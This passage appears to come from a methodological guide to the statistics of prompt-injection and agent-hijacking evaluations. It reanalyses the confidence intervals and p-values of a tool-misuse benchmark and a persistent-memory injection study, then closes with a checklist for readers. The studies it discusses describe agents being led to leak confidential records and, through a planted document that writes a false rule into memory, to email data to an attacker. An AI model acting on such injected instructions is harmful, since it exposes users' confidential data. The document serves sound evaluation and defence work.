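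Testers also have to decide how to score runs that crash or time out. Suppose 5 of Defence B's 20 runs had crashed, 3 attacks had succeeded and 12 had failed. The attack success rate is 20% if the testers drop the crashed runs, 15% if they count them as safe and 40% if they count them as successes. Combining the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for 3 successes in 20 runs with the upper limit for 8 in 20 gives a range of 3% to 64%.

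Dropping crashed runs is harmless only if the crashes are unrelated to the attack. An injected instruction that sends an agent into a long series of tool calls may cause a timeout in the same runs where the attack is working. A sound rule, written before the experiment, is to repeat runs that crash before the agent reads the attack, keep all other crashed runs, and report how many there were. The rules should also cover broken outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study whose judge counted responses as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text or unknown-word marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

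### Attackers who adapt

An interval from a fixed set of attacks applies only to attacks drawn the same way. As with pooled zero results, its upper limit does not apply to the strongest attack in the set or to attacks that nobody tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported near-zero rates for most of the 12.

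*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a test in which red teamers developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then measured them on held-out tasks. Against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Picking the best of the new attacks may have inflated the 81% figure slightly, but it cannot explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

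Selecting the tested attack with the highest measured success rate overstates how well that attack works. The result also understates what an attacker could do, because it leaves out untested attacks. The sizes of these two errors are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Reusing attacks from tests of less robust models is especially likely to understate the risk. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the public competition against 13 models, attacks that worked on the more robust models often transferred to the less robust ones, but not the other way around.

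## Two published tables, read step by step

Two studies from 2026 describe their methods in enough detail for a reader to check the statistics. One compares three sets of instructions on six models, and the other compares six defences on nine models. Both use sound formulas, but each has far more runs than independent observations.

### The GAP benchmark

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, test whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also avoid carrying them out with tools. The requests press an agent to retrieve or pass on confidential records. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the model attempts a forbidden tool call, and all other runs count as safe. Every request ran under three system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model: one neutral, one with an added safety warning and one urging the model to use its tools.

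| Model | Neutral | Safety warning | Tool use urged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Each rate is based on about 756 runs and has a Clopper-Pearson interval. Claude's safe rate under the neutral prompt is 80%, with a printed interval of 77% to 83%. Since 80% of 756 is 604.8, a reader can check the interval using 605 safe runs. BETA.INV(0.025, 605, 152) returns 0.770 and BETA.INV(0.975, 606, 151) returns 0.828, which round to the printed limits. The exact count can't be recovered, because every count from 602 to 608 rounds to 80%.

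The interval is correct for 756 independent runs, but the safe rate needs careful reading because Claude made no tool call in 74% of them, and such runs automatically count as safe. When Claude did use a tool, only 24% of runs were safe, compared with 11% to 15% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira report this and warn that the safe rate describes what a model did, not how well it judges requests. DeepSeek also appeared safer when urged to use tools, because it responded by making fewer tool calls of every kind.

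### 84 prompts, 252 runs or 756

The benchmark covers six fields of work, such as finance and law, with seven scenarios in each and two wordings of each scenario, which makes 84 distinct prompts. Running each prompt three times gives 252 runs for each combination of model and system prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira ran everything in three monitoring modes, which brings the total to 756 runs per combination. In the first mode nothing monitored the agent, in the second a program silently logged its tool calls, and in the third the program blocked forbidden calls.

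The table of rates uses 756 runs per cell, but the description of the statistical tests gives 252. The difference matters for the main claim that 16 of 18 comparisons between system prompts remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.05/18, or 0.0028. The two comparisons that are not significant are both between the neutral prompt and the one urging tool use. The paper includes their p-values, so a reader can work out which number of runs the tests used.

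The test is a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates and n is the number of runs in each group. For Claude, the rates are 80% and 74%. With 756 runs, the standard error is 2.16 percentage points and z is 2.77. With 252 runs, the standard error is 3.75 points and z is 1.60.

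| Comparison | Printed p-value | Recomputed with 252 runs | Recomputed with 756 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 80% and 74% | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| Kimi, 30% and 25% | 0.017 | 0.21 | 0.029 |

The recomputed values are approximate because the rates are rounded to whole percentages. Rounding can explain the remaining differences if the tests used 756 runs, but not if they used 252, since even the most favourable unrounded rates would then give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.13. The paper also gives a p-value of 7.5 × 10⁻³³ for DeepSeek's rise from 21% to 50%, which is within rounding of the result for 756 runs, whereas 252 runs would give about 10⁻¹¹. The tests therefore used all 756 runs.

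### Repeats of a shared prompt

The 756 runs in a cell are almost equivalent to nine repeats of each of 84 prompts. Silent logging cannot affect the model, and blocking has no effect until the model attempts a forbidden call, when the run already counts as unsafe. Pooling the three modes is therefore reasonable, but it adds only repeats, not new prompts.

The more often runs of the same prompt agree, the less information the repeats add. If they always agreed, Claude's 80% would be based on 84 observations, and the Clopper-Pearson interval would be about 70% to 88%. The prompts are also related, because all six fields use the same seven scenario types. Claude's safe rate varied from 49% in infrastructure work to 98% in human resources. If the six fields are a fair sample of fields of this kind, a t interval for Claude's average safe rate across such fields runs from 60% to 99%. A prediction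 interval for one new field would be much wider, from about 28% to 100%. The published interval of 77% to 83% applies only to further runs of much the same prompts.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the z-test ignores the correlation between repeats, and they check the results by keeping one randomly chosen run per configuration. Of the 16 significant comparisons, 13 remained significant with each of 100 random choices. They report about 84 runs per cell in this check, but the printed rates suggest 252. Recomputing all 18 tests from those rates gives 16 results below the corrected threshold with 756 runs per cell, 13 with 252 and about 10 with 84. With 84 runs, 13 would pass the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. They probably kept one run in each of the three monitoring modes, which would have reduced the repeats of each prompt from nine to three and left much of the dependence in place.

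The test also does not account for all three system prompts facing the same 84 requests, which tends to make its p-values too large, while counting repeats as independent makes them too small. For a claim about these 84 requests alone, the z-test is cautious, since the difficulty of the requests does not vary between conditions. For a claim about similar requests in general, which error is larger depends on how consistently a system prompt changes the result from one request to another. Suppose that safe rates vary equally between requests under two system prompts. With nine repeats, the z-test is then too lenient unless the requests' true safe rates under the two system prompts have a correlation above 8/9, which is possible but would be surprising.

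A better test would calculate each request's safe rate under both system prompts and analyse the 84 differences. Cartagena and Teixeira have published all the scored runs, so anyone can do this. Readers without the data could still calculate a paired standard error if papers reported the correlation r between the two sets of scores, as Miller recommends:

paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

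With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which does not follow from the formula. Pairing is often possible even with incomplete records. In one benchmark used by Karamchandani and colleagues, the result files did not identify the tasks, so the researchers added up the five task results for each tool and repeat, then paired those totals across versions.

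The finding that system prompts matter holds despite these problems. GPT-5.2's safe rate rose from 31% to 73% with the safety warning, a difference that would pass the corrected threshold even with 84 runs per cell. All six models improved with the warning, which by itself gives a sign-test p-value of 0.031. The smaller effects are less certain. For example, GLM's fall from 23% to 15% when the prompt urged tool use easily passes the threshold with 756 runs per cell, but has a p-value of 0.19 with 84.

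### A null result built into the measure

Cartagena and Teixeira also report that blocking forbidden calls did not deter models from attempting them. No model's safe rate differed significantly between the unmonitored and blocking modes, and the largest difference was 4.5 percentage points. For these comparisons, which have 252 runs per group, they give a minimum detectable difference of 10 to 13 points, and they rightly note that a smaller deterrent effect remains possible.

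The design is a more serious obstacle to testing deterrence than the sample size. A model learns that a rule exists only when the program refuses a call, but by then the attempt has already made the run unsafe, so later restraint cannot change the score. Blocking could affect the safe rate only indirectly, for example because the program also removes personal data from tool outputs. A larger sample would narrow the interval around zero without testing deterrence. Testing it would require counting further attempts after the first refusal, which the researchers list as future work.

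### The persistent-memory study

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tests defences for agents that keep a memory between sessions. In the attack, a planted document leads the agent to save a false company rule, which it follows in a later session by emailing confidential material to the attacker. Leong tested nine open-weight (downloadable) models without a defence and with each of six defences. Each of these 63 combinations, or cells, had 40 attack runs, for a total of 2,520, and there were as many control runs without an attack.

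Four of the defences filter text, two by inspecting the user's request and two by inspecting retrieved documents. Prompt Hardening adds security rules to the model's instructions. Memory Sandbox removes the tool that reads saved facts. The attack success rates are:

| Models | No defence | Each of four filters | Prompt Hardening | Memory Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
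| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All nine pooled | 88.6% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

For each cell, Leong planned a BCa bootstrap interval, or a Wilson interval if all 40 runs had the same outcome. The Wilson rule applied to 62 of the 63 attack cells, which had either 0 or 40 successes. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B without a defence, where one run timed out before the agent sent anything. The Wilson interval is 0% to 8.8% for a cell with no successes and 91.2% to 100% for a cell with 40.

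Leong's intervals for differences are also conservative. For 40 successes in 40 trials against 0 in 40, subtracting the opposite Wilson limits gives a reduction of 82.5 to 100 percentage points, whereas Newcombe's method would put the lower limit at 87.6. Leong then uses Fisher's test with Holm's correction to determine which differences are significant. All these calculations would be appropriate for 40 independent trials.

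### What 40 repeats at temperature 0 measure

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. At temperature 0 it always chooses the most probable token. Leong used this setting for the nine models, so each cell contains 40 attempts at nearly the same calculation. If one attempt succeeds, the other 39 should usually succeed too, so the 40 attempts give little more information than one independent trial.

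Repeated runs at temperature 0 can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation on shared servers to how the servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and all the text after it may then differ. The same calculation on the same machine gives the same answer if the group size is fixed, but different hardware or software may give another.

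Repeated runs can give different outputs even at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. With software designed to remove the effect of group size, all 1,000 were identical. *The Great Pretender* sent each prompt ten times at temperature 0 and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyses 60,000 agent runs, switching to temperature 0 never reduced the variation between repeated evaluations and sometimes increased it.

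This variation shows how stable one result is under small disturbances, but it does not make the repeats a sample of different attacks or conditions. Leong describes the intervals as estimates of stability within a condition. An interval of 0% to 8.8% therefore applies to the success rate in further runs on the same server in the same state. It does not limit the success rate for a reworded document or a different server.

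Temperature 0 can also make a close decision look certain. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and at the normal temperature its chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At temperature 0, every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%, which triples the variance between questions. In a security test with one such decision, an attack that works 55% of the time at the normal temperature would succeed in all 40 runs at temperature 0. The relation is less simple for an agent, which makes many decisions in a row, but 40 successes in 40 runs still does not show that the attack would work nearly as often at the normal temperature.

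### Nine models or 360 runs

The pooled attack success rate without a defence is 88.6% (319 successes in 360 runs), with a printed interval of 84.9% to 91.6% that assumes the runs are independent. But the attack succeeded in essentially every run against eight models and never against one, so no model has a success rate near the pooled figure.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this kind of error pseudoreplication. If a researcher averages 20 runs into one score per model, the unit of analysis is the model. For a claim about models in general, Leong's result is eight vulnerable models out of nine, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 52% to 99.7%, seven times as wide as the printed one.

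Even this wider interval assumes that the nine models are a random sample. Leong chose them because they had failed an earlier test of 18 models, in which 11 always obeyed the planted rule. The 8 in 9 therefore mainly measures how often models already known to fail will fail again. The earlier test is a better guide to how common the weakness is. Its 11 in 18 gives an interval of 36% to 83%, though those 18 models were not a random sample either. Six of the nine also belong to the Qwen family, so they may share weaknesses. Leong states all of this, limits the conclusions to the models tested, and puts the effective number of independent observations closer to the number of models than to 5,040.

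The verdict on Prompt Hardening depends on whether the unit of analysis is the run or the model. Its pooled rate is 77.8%, against 88.6% with no defence. If the runs were independent, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. But the whole reduction comes from Qwen-3.5-122B, which went from 40 successes to none. Because only one of the nine models improved, McNemar's test on models gives a p-value of 1.

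Memory Sandbox did better, stopping the attack on eight models and enabling it on one. Counting each model as one observation gives a p-value of 0.039. A Bonferroni correction for six defences would require a p-value below 0.0083, so the count of models alone does not establish the benefit. The logs are more direct evidence, because the agents had to read the saved rule before acting on it and the defence removes their means of reading it. The logs also show that the defence can fail. When Leong tested other models on Amazon's servers, three found the planted document again and followed it directly, in 39, 13 and 22 of 40 runs.

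### Results that reversed between sessions

Several of the nine models gave opposite results when Leong repeated a test later, restarted the server or updated its software. The table lists three of them.

| Configuration | First result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B with Memory Sandbox | 0 of 40 in April | 40 of 40 in June, 0 of 7 in October |
| QwQ-32B with no defence | 0 of 40 in April | 10 of 10 in June |
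| Qwen-3.5-122B with no defence | 60 of 60 after one start of the server | 0 of 5 after another |

For Qwen-3-32B, Fisher's test comparing April with June gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³. As far as Leong could tell from the code, the two configurations were the same. The p-value rules out chance variation between independent runs, but the difference came from some unrecorded feature of the session, not from the defence. A comparison between two defences tested in different months could produce an equally small p-value even if the defences were equally good.

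If each session counts as one trial, the attack succeeded in one of three, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.8% to 91%. The April interval of 0% to 8.8% did not reflect this uncertainty, and more runs in April would have narrowed that interval further.

The April and June tests of QwQ-32B used the same machine, model weights and software version. The first consequential difference between them was a single token in the model's reasoning during the third session. That token changed the name of a saved fact and led to the opposite result in the fourth session. Leong had not recorded every detail of the April system and could not identify the cause.

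Leong responds by crediting a defence only if the attack succeeds without it in more than one environment and the protected and unprotected runs behave alike until the defence acts. Leong withholds several apparently perfect results that do not meet these conditions. The companion study, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), notes that its Wilson intervals exclude variation between prompts and sessions, and uses the prompt as the unit for broader claims.

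An error in the test software can distort a result more than any of these sources of variation. An earlier version of Leong's paper reported an attack success rate of 12.2% for GPT-5.1, from 172 runs, with an interval of 8.1% to 17.9%. A bug had replaced the planted rule in the agent's memory with a meaningless word. After Leong fixed it, the attack succeeded in 10 of 10 runs. Putting the bug back on the same day reduced this to 0 of 10. Leong withdrew the earlier figures and lists each claim that depended on them.

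### From 115 comparisons to 108

Before collecting the data, Leong recorded 115 planned comparisons in the project's version history: 54 of attack success with and without a defence, 45 of how often the agent attempted its legitimate task, and 16 between models. The final analysis has 108. Leong dropped the other seven, which involved QwQ-32B, after seeing in the baseline results that the attack never succeeded on that model without a defence, and discloses this timing.

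Dropping comparisons makes Holm's correction less strict, but the number of significant results fell from 12 to 10 because some of the dropped comparisons were significant. The change in the first threshold, from 0.05/115 to 0.05/108, is irrelevant when nearly every p-value is either close to 1 or below 10⁻²⁰. One of the lost results was for QwQ-32B, where adding Memory Sandbox raised attack success from 0 of 40 to 40 of 40. The stated reason for the exclusion was that a defence cannot reduce a rate of zero, but it can raise one. QwQ-32B was the only model in the main experiment on which a defence increased attack success.

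Leong discusses this reversal at length, reports the count for all 115 comparisons and explains that the result did not recur. A reader who saw only the list of ten would still get too favourable a picture of Memory Sandbox. The list also includes two comparisons for Qwen-3.5-122B, whose baseline did not reproduce, and one between QwQ-32B and another model. Leong marks all three as unstable, which leaves seven. All seven compare Memory Sandbox against no defence, and one is for Qwen-3-32B, the model whose June result was the opposite.

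### Checks for a table of attack and defence results

These checks apply to any table of this kind, and the first few need only the paper and a spreadsheet.

1. Find out what counts as a success and whether it could have happened. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs, but the user had asked only for a draft and the model sent no email to anyone. When the user supplied the content and asked it to send the message, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 runs.
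2. Rebuild one interval from the percentage and the number of trials. If it does not match, try the other trial counts that the paper mentions.
3. Divide the number of trials into prompts, repeats, settings and sessions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a good example with a table that lists rows beside independent units, such as 195 rows from 75 prompts.
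4. Choose the unit that fits the claim and recalculate. A claim about attacks in general needs many prompts, and a claim about models in general needs many models.
5. Ask how the researchers chose the models, attacks and defences. An interval cannot correct for models selected because they had already failed.
6. Look for a direct comparison of the two rates, paired if they share prompts. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, resamples whole cases to keep related queries together, which is sound. But it then treats overlapping intervals as a sign that there is little evidence of improvement, when an interval for the paired difference would be a better test.
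7. Recompute the p-value closest to the threshold, since it is the most sensitive to the number of trials. Then see whether it would survive with the number of distinct prompts in place of the number of runs.
8. Count every comparison in the family, including those the researchers dropped, and find out when they dropped them. If the paper gives results for both the full and the reduced family, compare which findings differ as well as how many.
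9. For a result of "no difference", check that the experiment could have shown one. The interval should exclude differences large enough to matter, and the measure must be able to change when the defence works.
10. See how the researchers handled failed runs. Karamchandani and colleagues recalculate their results with failures dropped, counted as successful attacks and counted as unsuccessful ones. Li and colleagues, in *PACE*, remove a cell from the main table if more than 5% of its runs fail for technical reasons, and report it separately.
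11. Look for other choices that could change the result without any new data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of its own ranking of eight model variants, found four further results that depended on undocumented choices, including how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable.
12. Check whether anyone repeated the main result on another day, after a restart or on another server. If nobody did, treat the table as a record of one session, even if every cell has hundreds of runs.
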